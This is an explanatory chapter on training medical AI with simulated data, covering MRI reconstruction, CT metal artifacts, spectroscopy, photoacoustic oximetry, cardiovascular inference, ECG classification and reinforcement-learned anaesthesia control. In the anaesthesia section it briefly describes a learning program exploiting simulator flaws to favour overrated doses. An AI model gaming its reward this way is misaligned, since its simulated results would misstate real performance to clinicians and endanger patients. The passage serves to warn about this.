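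## Reconstructing scans from simulated measurements

An MRI scanner's receiver coils measure how strongly each spatial frequency is present, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. These measurements fill a grid called k-space, which a computer converts into an image with a Fourier transform. The scanner fills k-space one line at a time, so skipping lines shortens the scan. A neural network can learn to produce a clean image from the remaining lines.

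To train the network, developers need complete k-space data, so that they can remove some lines and use the full image as the correct answer. Hospitals rarely keep these raw measurements, but developers can simulate them, and for this task the simulated scan does not have to show a human body.

### The forward model of an MRI scan

The measurements follow from the image by the equation

y = M · F · S · x + n

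- x is the image. Each point has a brightness and a phase (the position of the signal in its cycle), which together form a complex number.
- S holds the coil sensitivities. Several receiver coils surround the body, and each picks up nearby tissue most strongly. Multiplying x by S gives one unevenly weighted image per coil.
- F is the Fourier transform, which converts each coil's image into k-space.
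- M is the mask. It keeps the lines that the scanner measures and sets the skipped ones to zero.
- n is random noise, and y is the data that the scanner delivers.

If the scanner skips every second line, the image folds over on itself, and each point shows the sum of two points that lie half an image apart. Differences between the coils make it possible to separate them. Suppose points A and B have brightnesses of 10 and 5. Coil 1 has a sensitivity of 0.9 at A and 0.2 at B, and coil 2 has 0.3 and 0.8. Leaving out a constant factor, the coils record:

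- coil 1: 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 10
- coil 2: 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

Two equations are enough to recover the two brightnesses. If noise raises coil 1's reading by 0.1, the estimate for A is off by 0.12. If the coils were more alike, with sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.5 for one and 0.5 and 0.6 for the other, the same noise would shift the estimate by 0.55. Skipping more lines folds more points together and amplifies the noise further, which limits how much this calculation alone can speed up a scan. A network can speed up scans further because it also learns what images usually look like.

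The equation doesn't depend on what x shows, so a photograph of a street folds in the same way as a brain scan. The fetal brain simulator described earlier had to calculate the brightness of each tissue from its physical properties, but here the brightness is an input. The equation omits some effects, and Shimron and colleagues mention patient movement and changes in contrast while the scanner collects its lines.

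### Training on photographs

Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, trained a network called the Scalable Inverse Model (SIM) largely on ordinary photographs. For each simulated example, their program does the following:

1. It picks a photograph from a public collection, then crops, flips and resizes it at random. Two colour channels become the real and imaginary parts of x. The program spreads the phases over the full circle and draws the overall signal strength at random.
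2. It generates a new set of coils, usually eight. Each coil has a smooth, randomly placed bump of sensitivity and a phase that changes steadily across the image.
3. It multiplies the photograph by each coil's sensitivity, applies the Fourier transform and adds noise. The noise level varies widely, as it does between weak and strong magnets.
4. It reconstructs an image from the complete, noisy data. This is the correct answer.
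5. It applies the mask, and the remaining lines are the network's input.

The simulation randomises the coils and noise, a form of domain randomisation, because no developer could list every coil arrangement in use. The masks instead use the same skipping patterns as the later tests.

The network is a transformer, the general-purpose design behind large language models, with little knowledge of MRI built in. It estimates the folding error in each coil's image, removes it and combines the images. The version in the main comparison has 510 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It trained on 1.01 million simulated examples and 70,748 real brain slices from fastMRI Brain, a public collection from New York University. A second version, SIM-Zero, trained only on simulated examples.

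### Results on real measurements

Shang and colleagues tested SIM on 14 collections of real scans. One was a held-out part of fastMRI Brain. The other 13 differed from it in scanner, body part or type of scan, and the magnets ranged from 0.3 to 7 tesla. The researchers measured accuracy with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(maximum brightness² / mean squared error)

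A gain of 10 dB means the mean squared error is ten times smaller. In the main comparison, the researchers removed enough lines to make a scan 3.2 times faster. On eight unfamiliar test sets, SIM beat the best of nine rival methods by 1.06 to 3.95 dB, a 22 to 60% lower error. SIM-Zero did slightly worse than SIM but also beat every rival on these sets. Adding real brain scans to the training mainly improved results on fastMRI Brain itself.

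E2EVarNet, the best competing method trained on real scans, has the coil physics built into its design. Its score dropped by up to 10.01 dB between familiar and unfamiliar scans, a tenfold increase in error, while SIM's dropped by up to 5.64 dB, a 3.7-fold increase. Some of each drop is probably unrelated to transfer, because weak magnets produce noisy reference images and no method can predict the noise in skipped lines.

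SIM's larger training set and different design both contributed to its lead. When the researchers trained E2EVarNet on 1.1 million simulated examples, it did well on the familiar brain scans but worse than the transformer on unfamiliar ones.

#### Larger models and more data

The researchers also trained transformers with 11 million to 567 million parameters. When they used only real scans, the larger models memorised their training examples and did worse on new ones, even with 50,000 slices. With 50,000 simulated examples, the largest model did not have this problem. The 70,748 real slices vary much less than that many unrelated images would, because they come from 4,469 brain scans and neighbouring slices look alike.

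With enough simulated data, each doubling of the model's size reduced the error by roughly the same proportion, following a power law. This also held for real scans of unfamiliar kinds, where models trained on 1.1 million simulated examples were still improving at the largest size tested.

Leaving out parts of the simulator did more damage than changing the network's design. Scores fell when the random signal strengths, the random coils or the noise in the target images were removed. But a network trained on clean targets learns to remove noise that the real reference images contain, so its PSNR may fall even if its images are just as useful to a doctor.

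#### The radiologists' ratings

Shang and colleagues used a version with 1.01 billion parameters for a study with radiologists. The study used 150 scans from a hospital in Shenzhen, which had scanned 25 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 25 healthy people with three types of MRI. Two radiologists rated the original scans and the reconstructions by SIM and E2EVarNet at three speeds, without knowing which was which.

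At 3.2 times the speed, the raters judged every SIM reconstruction good enough for diagnosis and gave the top quality score in 95 to 97% of ratings. No E2EVarNet reconstruction scored above 3 out of 5. The table gives the share of ratings in which the raters judged an image useless for diagnosis at 5.1 times the speed.

| Type of scan | E2EVarNet | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100% | 4% |
| T2 | 66% | 0% |
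| FLAIR | 99% | 1% |

E2EVarNet was trained only on scans from New York, made on another manufacturer's machines. The study therefore shows how badly a network trained on one source can transfer, but it did not include a network trained on varied real data for comparison. The radiologists rated the quality of each reconstruction with the original beside it, and the study did not test whether they would reach the same diagnosis from the reconstruction alone.

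SIM also preserved quantities that doctors calculate from several images. In one volunteer's calf muscle after exercise, the recovery time of phosphocreatine, an energy store, was 282 seconds when calculated from the reconstructions and 279 seconds from the full data.

#### What the tests leave open

In these tests, the researchers simulated faster scans by deleting lines from existing data rather than scanning patients faster. In a real faster scan, the signal's timing changes and the patient moves differently, so the lines may not match those from a slow scan.

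The skipping pattern was also known in advance. The researchers trained SIM on the same evenly spaced masks they used for testing, and its accuracy fell markedly on a mask left out of training. A hospital with a different pattern would have to add it to the simulator and retrain the model.

Some of the reference images also come from incomplete measurements. The Shenzhen hospital's scanner skipped lines to save time, collecting the T1 scans at 2.6 times normal speed and the others at 2.2 times. The researchers filled the gaps with a standard algorithm and treated the result as complete data. Data filled in this way may be easier to reconstruct than actual measurements, which probably matters more for the claim of diagnostic quality than for the comparison with E2EVarNet.

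### Raw data made from finished images

Finished MRI images are much easier to download than raw k-space data, so researchers often apply a Fourier transform to the images and use the result as raw data. Shimron and colleagues call the misleading results of this practice "implicit data crimes", by analogy with the inverse crime, in which researchers use the same equation to produce the test data and to solve the problem. To measure the effect, they processed raw knee scans in controlled steps, then trained and tested three reconstruction methods on each version.

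Many scanners enlarge images by zero-padding, which surrounds the measured k-space with zeros before the Fourier transform. They then merge the coil images and discard the phase, which fills the padded edge with artificial values. If a researcher transforms the stored image back, the result looks like a large, complete k-space, but the true measurements lie only at its centre.

Masks often sample the centre more densely than the edge, so most of the lines they skip are artificial ones added by padding. Shimron and colleagues used masks that kept 17% of the grid, which looks like a sixfold speed-up. With the twofold padding that is the default on many scanners, these masks kept 24% or 38% of the true measurements, depending on how strongly they favoured the centre, so the real speed-up was only 4.1-fold or 2.6-fold.

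JPEG compression causes a similar error. It discards fine detail, so the method has less to recover. The reference image has lost the same detail, so the error score does not reflect the loss. The table shows how much processing lowered the measured error on knee scans at a nominal fourfold speed-up.

| Method | Twofold padding | Heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing (finds a simple image that fits the data) | −34% | −39% |
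| Dictionary learning (builds the image from a few learned patterns) | −42% | −15% |
| Neural network | −41% | −36% |

None of these improvements is real. When the researchers trained a network on padded data and tested it on the same scans without padding, it performed up to 47% worse than on padded data, and fine details in the knee became blurred. The test set had only 122 slices from seven people. Even the "unprocessed" data were images with merged coils and no phase, so the study does not measure the loss on complete raw data from several coils.

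Discarding the phase also makes the task easier, because the k-space of an image without phase is symmetric and half of it determines the rest. Shang and colleagues avoided this by using two colour channels to give each photograph a phase. They too started from finished pictures, but they applied simulated coil sensitivities before the Fourier transform, added noise to the resulting k-space and did most of their testing on measured k-space. Models trained on processed images can therefore transfer well if the simulator restores what the processing removed.

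Shimron and colleagues recommend that researchers look for padding in k-space, crop it away and report every processing step. Testing several methods on the same processed data can still show which is better, but the speed-ups claimed from that data are not comparable with those from raw data.

### Metal implants in CT scans

Metal fillings, screws and artificial hips produce streaks and dark bands in CT images because very few X-rays pass through them. The simulator in *VoxelSynth3D* (2026) sends at least 150,000 photons along each line. If a line crosses 2 cm of the densest metal, about seven of 150,000 photons get through (a fraction of exp(−5 × 2)), before counting absorption by tissue. Reconstruction spreads the error from these unreliable readings across the image. Mihandoust, Sheikhzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based metal artifact reduction in CT for head and neck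 radiotherapy*, report that the distorted CT values can cause errors of 5 to 20% in the radiation dose calculated for a patient.

A network could learn to remove metal streaks by training on pairs of scans of the same patient with and without metal. Such pairs are rare because doctors seldom remove an implant, as *Cone-Beam CT Image Quality Enhancement Using A Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) points out. Developers therefore add simulated metal to clean CT scans and compute the streaks it would cause. The physics of attenuation is well known, but developers have to guess the alloy, the shape of the implant and the amount of scatter. *VoxelSynth3D*, for example, models the metal as one to three ellipsoids and presents its images as a controlled benchmark, not as calibrated scanner physics.

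Liao, Lin and colleagues (2019) warned in *ADN* that networks trained on simulated metal artifacts often do poorly on clinical scans. Their network learns from real scans with metal and unrelated scans without it, so it doesn't need simulated pairs of the same scan with and without metal.

*Investigation of domain gap problem in several deep-learning-based CT metal artefact reduction* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compares six networks, four trained on simulated metal and two that can learn from unpaired scans. The table gives their PSNR on simulated metal and the researchers' judgement by eye on real torso scans, which have no metal-free reference. For the real scans, the researchers trained the two networks that can learn from unpaired scans on real images.

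| Method | Simulated, teeth | Simulated, torso | Real torso scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.7 dB | 26.9 dB | – |
| Interpolation, no network | 34.0 dB | 36.2 dB | Adds new streaks |
| Basic network | 39.0 dB | 44.4 dB | Distorts brightness |
| I-DL-MAR | 39.2 dB | 44.3 dB | Good |
| DudoNet | 39.4 dB | 44.7 dB | Good |
| DudoNet++ | 41.6 dB | 46.0 dB | Partial |
| CycleGAN, with extra loss | 34.5 dB | 34.5 dB | Changes anatomy |
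| ADN | 33.2 dB | 36.9 dB | Removes only thin streaks |

DudoNet++ performed best on simulated metal but not on real torso scans. The two networks that transferred well, I-DL-MAR and DudoNet, start from an image made after a program has replaced the corrupted readings behind the metal with values interpolated from their neighbours. This removes most of the simulator's errors, so the network only has to repair the interpolation errors, which are similar in simulated and real scans. However, some structures near the metal are blurred or lost.

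None of the six methods did well on real dental scans, where patients often had several implants with complicated shapes. The CycleGAN replaced damaged areas with implausible teeth. The better results on the torso are also less certain, because the public torso collection contains only finished images. The researchers had to compute the X-ray readings from these images, so no method used the scanner's own readings.

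Recent networks still have trouble with real metal. *Diffusion Model Regularized Implicit Neural Representation for CT Metal Artifact Reduction* (2025) tested two established networks, InDuDoNet+ and DuDoDp, on a patient's dental scan. Both erased parts of real teeth and added new streaks between the implants, but the paper presents a competing method and judges only this one case by eye. For *Splat-Based Metal Artifact Reduction in Cone-Beam CT via Compact Attenuation Modeling* (2026), researchers scanned garlic, an avocado and other foods with and without metal, which gave them metal-free reference scans. The pretrained network OSCNet reconstructed the foods poorly, although food is also very different from any patient data it might have trained on.

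The largest public benchmark for reducing metal artifacts in CT does not establish whether methods trained on simulated scans work on real ones. Haneda, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *AAPM CT metal artifact reduction grand challenge*, report that more than 70% of the teams, which trained on 14,000 simulated scans, beat NMAR, a standard method that uses no neural network. The organiser, the AAPM (American Association of Physicists in Medicine), calls the 29 scoring cases clinical but also refers to their "inserted metals". According to *MGMAR* (2026), the eight scoring measures include the accuracy of CT values and structural similarity, which normally require a correct image for comparison. This suggests that the metal was simulated in the scoring cases too. *Image-Domain CT Metal Artifact Reduction Using an Endpoint-Conditioned Diffusion Bridge* (2026), which uses the challenge data,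 adds only one clinical case, and that case has no correct image for comparison.

Dose calculations provide a more practical test. Mihandoust and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of neural networks that correct for metal in head and neck scans and found five that checked the dose. The dose errors were below 3%, but one of the five used simulated fillings, and no study followed patients forward in time. A small error also does not prove that the network helped, because the error may be small without correction. In one study of 15 patients, the dose covering 98% of the target was off by an average of 0.08% after correction and 0.35% without it. The networks that scored highest on simulated metal, which process both the X-ray readings and the image, had no dose test.

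## Estimating quantities that cannot be measured in the patient

Researchers can test a reconstruction network against a complete scan, but they have no such reference for the concentration of a chemical in a living person's brain, the stiffness of an artery or the oxygen level at each point of a tissue. Invasive measurement of these quantities is often too risky or impossible, so a simulator is often the only source of labels.

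The missing labels also make testing harder. According to *Towards accurate quantitative photoacoustic imaging* (2020), a study of blood-oxygen estimates, researchers can't validate a method in living tissue without knowing the true oxygen levels there. Kirchner and Frenz used phantoms for the same reason. Other researchers compare their estimates with those of another imperfect device, or with values typical of healthy people.

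### GABA in the brain

GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid) is the main chemical that brain cells use to inhibit one another. In magnetic resonance spectroscopy, each chemical produces peaks at characteristic frequencies, and the area under a peak is proportional to the amount of the chemical. GABA's peaks are small and partly hidden by those of more plentiful chemicals such as creatine. The MEGA-PRESS technique records the signal twice, with and without a pulse that alters GABA's peaks, and subtracts one recording from the other. This removes much of the overlap but leaves a noisier signal.

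*The Sim-to-Real Gap in MRS Quantification* trained neural networks on 100,000 simulated spectra. Each was made by mixing spectra of GABA and four other chemicals, calculated from quantum mechanics, in varying proportions and adding noise. The networks estimated the amount of each chemical as a fraction of the most plentiful one in the sample. On 2,000 other simulated spectra, the three best networks had average GABA errors of 0.024 to 0.026. Their estimates explained about 99% of the variation in the true GABA values and almost 100% for creatine.

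The researchers then tested the networks on 144 real spectra from 112 phantoms, which were solutions and gels containing known amounts of the chemicals. The GABA errors were six to eight times as large as in simulation. In a phantom whose most plentiful chemical has a concentration of 15 millimoles per litre, an error of 0.161 amounts to 2.4 millimoles per litre, which is more GABA than some of the phantoms contained.

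One suspected cause was the linewidth, the width of a peak at half its height. All the simulated peaks were 2 Hz wide, whereas those in the phantoms ranged from about 1 to 10 Hz. Peaks are wider when the signal fades faster after each pulse, as it does in an uneven magnetic field.

Wide peaks overlap their neighbours. Suppose GABA's peak is one tenth as tall as a neighbouring peak 10 Hz away. With a linewidth of 2 Hz, the neighbour's tail adds about 1% of its own height at GABA's position, which is a tenth of the GABA peak's height. With a linewidth of 10 Hz, the tail adds 20%, which is twice the GABA peak's height. A network trained only on 2 Hz peaks has not been trained to correct for this much overlap.

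The researchers retrained the networks on spectra with linewidths drawn evenly from 1 to 10 Hz. The table gives the average errors on the phantoms, alongside those of LCModel, a widely used program that fits a weighted sum of known spectra.

| Method | GABA, fixed linewidth | GABA, varied linewidth | All five chemicals, fixed | All five chemicals, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (also learns to clean the spectrum) | 0.161 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
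| Convolutional network | 0.203 | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.133 |
| FCNN (an earlier published design) | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| LCModel (no training) | 0.220 | – | 0.144 | – |

All three networks did better than LCModel on GABA, even with the fixed linewidth. Varying the linewidth clearly helped the convolutional network, but the other two improved on GABA by less than the margin of error, which was about 0.02 on each figure. The gains were probably small because half of the phantoms had linewidths below 2 Hz, so the fixed setting already suited many of them. The researchers also chose the 1 to 10 Hz range to cover the linewidths they had measured in the test phantoms, which slightly favours the retrained networks.

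The remaining error is about six times the error in simulation. One possible cause is that the simulated spectrum of NAA, another brain chemical, contains a small feature that is absent from real recordings. This feature appears in every simulated spectrum with NAA, even with added noise, so the networks may have learned to rely on it. LCModel used spectra from the same simulations, so some of the simulator's errors may have affected it too.

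These phantoms also lacked fat and the broad background signal that proteins and other large molecules produce in living tissue. That background overlaps GABA's main peak, so the test cannot show whether a network would mistake it for GABA. The test may also rank methods incorrectly. LCModel did better on the phantoms' unedited spectra than on the difference between the two recordings, but the subtraction is partly meant to separate GABA from this background. The researchers therefore consider phantom tests necessary but not sufficient.

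### Blood oxygen from light and sound

Photoacoustic imaging can estimate blood oxygen because haemoglobin, the pigment in red blood cells, changes colour when it picks up oxygen. Suppose haemoglobin absorbs 0.5 units of light with oxygen and 1.4 without at a wavelength of 750 nanometres (nm), and 1.1 with oxygen and 0.7 without at 850 nm. Blood that is 95% oxygenated then absorbs 0.545 units at 750 nm and 1.08 at 850 nm, a ratio of 1.98. The standard formula, called linear unmixing, calculates the oxygen level from such ratios.

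The formula assumes that equal amounts of light of both wavelengths reach the blood. If the tissue above the vessel lets through 20% less of the 850 nm light, the ratio falls to 1.59 and the formula gives 83% oxygenation. Blood that is 83% oxygenated produces the same ratio under tissue that dims both wavelengths equally. A network can't distinguish these cases using the two readings alone, so it has to rely on other wavelengths, the surrounding image or what was common in its training data.

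In the phantom study described earlier, Gröhl and colleagues trained one network on real phantoms and another on simulated copies of them. They also tested both networks on a different phantom, which contained a tube of real blood from which a chemical gradually removed the oxygen. The network trained on simulations estimated that the oxygen level fell from 60% to 45%, a range the researchers considered too narrow to be useful. The network trained on real phantoms gave a realistic starting value, but its range was only slightly wider than that of a simple calibration without a network.

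They then scanned nine living mice. In the aorta, the network trained on phantoms gave oxygen levels 8 percentage points higher than the calibration did. This was closer to the 94 to 98% expected in an anaesthetised mouse, but still too low. Both networks also blurred fine detail, probably because the phantoms contained only simple shapes. The expected range comes from the literature, so the test can show that an estimate is implausible but not how far it is from the true value in a particular mouse.

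#### How much the simulator's assumptions matter

In *Distribution-informed and wavelength-flexible data-driven photoacoustic oximetry*, Gröhl, Yeung and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly estimates of blood oxygen saturation depend on the simulator. They made a basic simulated training set and 24 variations, for example with smaller vessels, a layer of skin, a different light beam or a copy of a commercial scanner. They trained a network on each set and tested each network on all 25. The median error ranged from 0.5 to more than 35 percentage points. When the test data included melanin, the pigment in skin, and the training data did not, the error rose by 5.8 percentage points on average.

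A network trained on a mixture of all the simulated sets did better in simulation than networks trained on single sets, as domain randomisation would suggest. But in the forearm arteries of seven volunteers, where the oxygen level should be 95 to 100%, its median estimate was below 50%. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to recognise which simulated set an example came from, which does not help with a signal from outside those sets.

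A network trained with light entering at a single point gave an oxygen level of about 95% in the artery. This appeared to be the best result, but the researchers attribute it to chance because the network assigned high oxygen levels to nearly all the tissue near the surface and rarely gave an intermediate value anywhere. Training on data that simulated the scanner, the skin and the sound waves gave about 90% and a more plausible picture of the arm. All seven volunteers had light skin, so the test does not show how the method works on darker skin, where melanin matters most.

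The researchers also looked for a way to choose a training set without knowing the true oxygen levels. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution P of simulated signals with the distribution Q of real ones:

D = ½ × Σ P × log(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q × log(Q / M), where M = ½ × (P + Q)

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 0.69 if they do not overlap. The error tended to rise with D, both on the basic simulated set (correlation 0.76) and on a blood phantom in heavy water (0.74), which absorbs less of the light than ordinary water. For that phantom, the set with the smallest D gave an error of 4.2 points.

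In ordinary water the correlation disappeared (−0.1), but it was 0.72 after the researchers removed two outliers. One outlier was the network trained with the single point of light, which had the lowest error although its D value indicated a poor match. The researchers could identify the outliers only because they knew the true oxygen levels in the phantom, which a doctor would not know in a patient. D also compares only the signals, so it cannot detect concept shift.

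When the true value is unknown, a known change can partly test an estimate. The researchers scanned six mice before and after the animals breathed pure carbon dioxide, a fatal procedure that lowers blood oxygen. Linear unmixing showed blood oxygen in the aorta rising by 5 points, which could have been chance. Networks trained on two of the simulated sets showed it falling by 7 and 18 points. Both falls were in the right direction, but nobody knows which was closer to the true fall.

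### When several causes fit one signal

The oxygen example is a case of non-identifiability, which means that the signal alone doesn't determine its cause. The circulation offers an even simpler one. Ignoring the small pressure in the veins, average blood pressure is the product of two quantities:

pressure = cardiac output × vascular resistance

Cardiac output is the blood the heart pumps per minute, and vascular resistance describes how hard it is to push blood through the vessels. A pressure of 90 mmHg is consistent with an output of 5 litres per minute and a resistance of 18, or with an output of 6 litres per minute and a resistance of 15.

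Suppose a simulator contains only these two kinds of people, and three quarters of them have an output of 5 litres. The best answer for a pressure of 90 is then a 75% chance of 5 litres and a 25% chance of 6. If the developer had reversed the proportions, the best answer would also reverse, although the physics and the recording are the same. A network trained to give a single number that minimises squared error would answer 5.25 litres in the first case and 5.75 in the second, and no simulated person has either output. Simulating more people in the same proportions would not help.

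In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(cause | signal) ∝ P(signal | cause) × P(cause)

P(signal | cause) comes from the simulator's physics. P(cause), called the prior, is the developer's choice of how common each cause is. The prior hardly matters unless several causes could plausibly produce the signal, in which case it determines which one comes out as most likely.

Wehenkel, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models*, trained a network to give the whole range of causes that fit a signal, an approach called simulation-based inference. Their simulator calculates the flow and pressure of blood in the 116 largest arteries. It produces the pressure wave at the wrist and the light signal that a finger clip records with each heartbeat. Training works as follows:

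1. Draw a virtual person from the prior, with a particular heart rate, artery size, vascular resistance and so on.
2. Simulate that person's pulse wave and add noise.
3. Have the network turn the wave into a probability distribution q over the causes of interest.
4. Adjust the network to lower −log q(true cause).

In the two-person example, an answer of 50% for each output gives an average loss of 0.69, while an answer of 75% and 25% gives 0.56, the lowest possible. The network therefore learns the correct probabilities for the simulated population without anyone calculating P(signal | cause), which would be impractical for such a complicated simulator.

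The method showed that, for about half of the simulated people, the finger signal fitted two separate ranges of vascular resistance and of ejection time, the time the heart takes to push out blood with each beat. A single estimate would have hidden this ambiguity, and an average of the two ranges would be a poor guess. The two ranges might still be useful to a doctor who only needs to know whether a patient is at high risk.

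### Pulse waves from real patients

Wehenkel and colleagues tested their networks on eight-second recordings from 547 intensive care patients. Heart rate estimates transferred well, because heart rate depends on the length of a beat, which the simulator represents correctly. For ejection time, the error was close to that of a guess based on age and heart rate, although the estimates still correlated somewhat with the reference values.

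The simulator's five-number description of blood flow out of the heart is too simple for many real hearts. In simulation, the estimates of ejection time improved as the noise decreased, but the networks trained with the most noise transferred best to patients, probably because they could not rely on fine details that the simulator got wrong.

The prior was also wrong for these patients, because the simulated population consisted of healthy adults. To limit this problem, the researchers kept only recordings with heart rates and ejection times within the simulated range. A hospital could not apply the same filter, because ejection time is what it would be trying to estimate. The reference values for ejection time were also uncertain. No accepted standard method exists for obtaining ejection time from pulse waves, so the values were calculated using the patients' electrocardiograms (recordings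 of the heart's electrical activity).

In *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers* (2024), Manduchi, Wehenkel and colleagues extended the work to cardiac output and vascular resistance. They drew 80,000 virtual people, sampling heart rate, blood volume per beat and other heart properties evenly across their ranges, and discarded those with implausible blood pressures, leaving 32,246. Sampling evenly is still an assumption about which values are common, because it makes an unusual heart as likely as an ordinary one. They also added noise of random strength and turned some signals upside down.

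They tested the network on 10,348 pressure recordings from 49 patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery. For most patients, the correlation between estimated and measured cardiac output over time was above 0.7, although the network had never trained on a real recording. The network estimated absolute values much less reliably.

This combination is possible because a constant percentage error does not lower the correlation. If a patient's true output rises from 5 to 6 to 7 litres and the network estimates 4, 4.8 and 5.6, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is 20% too low. This could happen if the patient's arteries differ from the simulated ones in a way that does not change during the operation. The network could therefore help show whether a treatment is raising a patient's output, but not whether the output is dangerously low.

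Estimates of vascular resistance transferred less well. Part of their disagreement with the reference values may come from the monitor that supplied those values, since other researchers have questioned its accuracy. The estimates were also worse with the finger signal than with the pressure wave, and Manduchi and colleagues suspect the cause is the step in the simulator that converts pressure into a light signal.

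Fine-tuning on a mixture of simulated recordings and real ones from a few patients gave better results than either kind of data alone. The network learns from the simulated recordings how the wave changes with the output, and the real ones correct the level of its estimates. This requires measured outputs from some patients, so it would not work for a quantity that nobody can measure.

The average error fell when Manduchi and colleagues discarded recordings for which the network gave a wide range of possible causes. Many of these recordings were very noisy or had shapes that the simulator could not produce. However, a narrow range only means that few of the simulated people could have produced the signal, so the range can be narrow but wrong if the simulator's physics is inaccurate.

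### Simulated electrocardiograms

Some hidden causes become known after treatment. For example, certain abnormal heartbeats start near the outlet of the right or left ventricle, the heart's two main pumping chambers. A doctor can stop them by using a catheter to destroy the tissue where they begin, and the risk and duration of the procedure depend greatly on which side they start on. The electrocardiogram taken beforehand gives only indirect evidence of the side, but if destroying a particular spot ends the abnormal beats, that spot was the source.

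Doste, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *Training machine learning models with synthetic data*, built computer models of 16 patients' hearts from CT scans. They started abnormal beats at 12 sites in each heart and calculated the electrocardiogram for 13 electrode arrangements, which gave 2,496 simulated recordings. They trained a classifier either on the voltages or on features calculated from them, such as the height and area of each wave.

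They tested it on 334 patients from a hospital in Ningbo, China, and 31 from one in Barcelona. For comparison at each hospital, they trained the same kind of classifier on the other hospital's real recordings. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for right-sided and left-sided cases. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Training data | Input | Ningbo (334 patients) | Barcelona (31 patients) |
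|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Voltages | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Simulated | Features | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Real, other hospital | Voltages | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Real, other hospital | Features | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Simulated and real, other hospital | Voltages | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Simulated and real, other hospital | Features | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training on simulated recordings worked better than training on real ones in every matching comparison, and adding real recordings to the simulated ones did not improve the results. The margin was sometimes small. In Ningbo, a classifier trained on the voltages of 31 real patients came within two points of one trained on 2,496 simulated recordings. In Barcelona, a gap of eight points corresponds to two or three patients. A classifier trained on features from some Ningbo patients and tested on others scored 0.92, so the simulations did not replace real recordings from the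 same hospital.

The classifier trained on simulated features scored 0.97 on simulated recordings held out of training, partly because the simulated hearts varied less than real ones. All 16 were placed in the same chest model. The classifier misclassified some left-sided cases in Barcelona whose signals the simulator could not reproduce.

The choice of sites also set a prior, since seven of the 12 simulated sites were on the left, whereas only 77 of the 334 Ningbo patients had a left-sided source. Doste and colleagues regard the balanced set as an advantage because it gives the classifier enough examples of the rarer kind, but it also creates the prior shift described earlier. If the classifier is right in 86% of cases on each side, 90% of its "left" answers are correct in the simulated population but only 65% in Ningbo. Balanced accuracy does not show this difference. If the classifier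 outputs a probability, a developer can correct it with an estimate of how common each side is among the hospital's patients.

The drop from 0.97 to about 0.85 is a reason to be cautious about results from simulation alone. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, trained networks to locate an extra electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers of the heart. The networks were over 94% accurate across 24 regions, a much finer division than left and right. However, all 8,842 electrocardiograms came from a model of one healthy person's heart and chest, and the researchers did not test the networks on recordings from patients. They call the findings preliminary.

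## Systems trained by interacting with simulated patients

The models described so far return an image, an outline or an estimate, and their answer doesn't change the patient. A program that doses a drug, moves a surgical tool or questions a patient acts repeatedly, and each action affects what happens next. Developers train such a program on a simulated patient, which responds to each action before the program chooses the next one. They call the program's rule for choosing actions its policy.

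Small errors can build up when a policy treats a patient over many steps. If a simulated patient clears 10% of a drug from the body each minute, a policy that gives 10 mg a minute keeps the amount steady at 100 mg. In a real patient who clears only 8% a minute, the same policy raises the amount from 100 mg to 102 mg after one minute and eventually to 125 mg. A policy can also make mistakes that lead to situations absent from its training, where further mistakes are more likely. If the chance of such a mistake is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. Feedback limits both problems, because a policy that measures the drug's effect can lower the dose.

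A learning program can also exploit flaws in the simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours those that bring the most. Suppose 15 doses are equally good in reality, but the simulator overrates or underrates each by one point at random. The program will almost certainly settle on an overrated dose, so its simulated results will look better than its real ones.

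### Controlling anaesthesia

Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, trained a controller on simulated patients and then tried it on healthy volunteers. The controller doses propofol, a drug given through a vein to keep patients unconscious, and aims to hold the bispectral index (BIS) at a target. A monitor calculates the BIS from the brain's electrical activity, on a scale from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake).

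The simulator divides the body into three compartments. The drug enters the central one and moves between it and two others, one that takes up the drug rapidly and one that does so slowly:

dA_c/dt = u + k_rc × A_r + k_sc × A_s − (k_c0 + k_cr + k_cs) × A_c

dA_r/dt = k_cr × A_c − k_rc × A_r

dA_s/dt = k_cs × A_c − k_sc × A_s

A_c, A_r and A_s are the amounts of drug in the central, rapid and slow compartments, and u is the infusion rate. Each k is the fraction of the drug that moves per minute, so k_cr is the rate from the central compartment to the rapid one. The body breaks down the drug at the rate k_c0. The controller can therefore raise the concentration quickly, but can only wait for it to fall.

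The brain responds with a delay, which a fourth equation represents:

dC_e/dt = k_e0 × (C_c − C_e)

C_c is the concentration in the central compartment, and C_e is the concentration where the drug acts. Moore and colleagues set k_e0 to 0.17 per minute, so if C_c jumps to a new level and stays there, C_e gets halfway to that level in about four minutes. A small neural network, fitted to measurements from 18 volunteers, converts C_e into a BIS value.

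Every five seconds, the controller looks at how far the BIS is from its target and how that gap has changed over the last 15 seconds. It then picks one of 15 infusion rates. The reward is minus the size of the gap. The training method, Q-learning, keeps a table of Q(s, a), the estimated future reward from taking action a in situation s, and updates it after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

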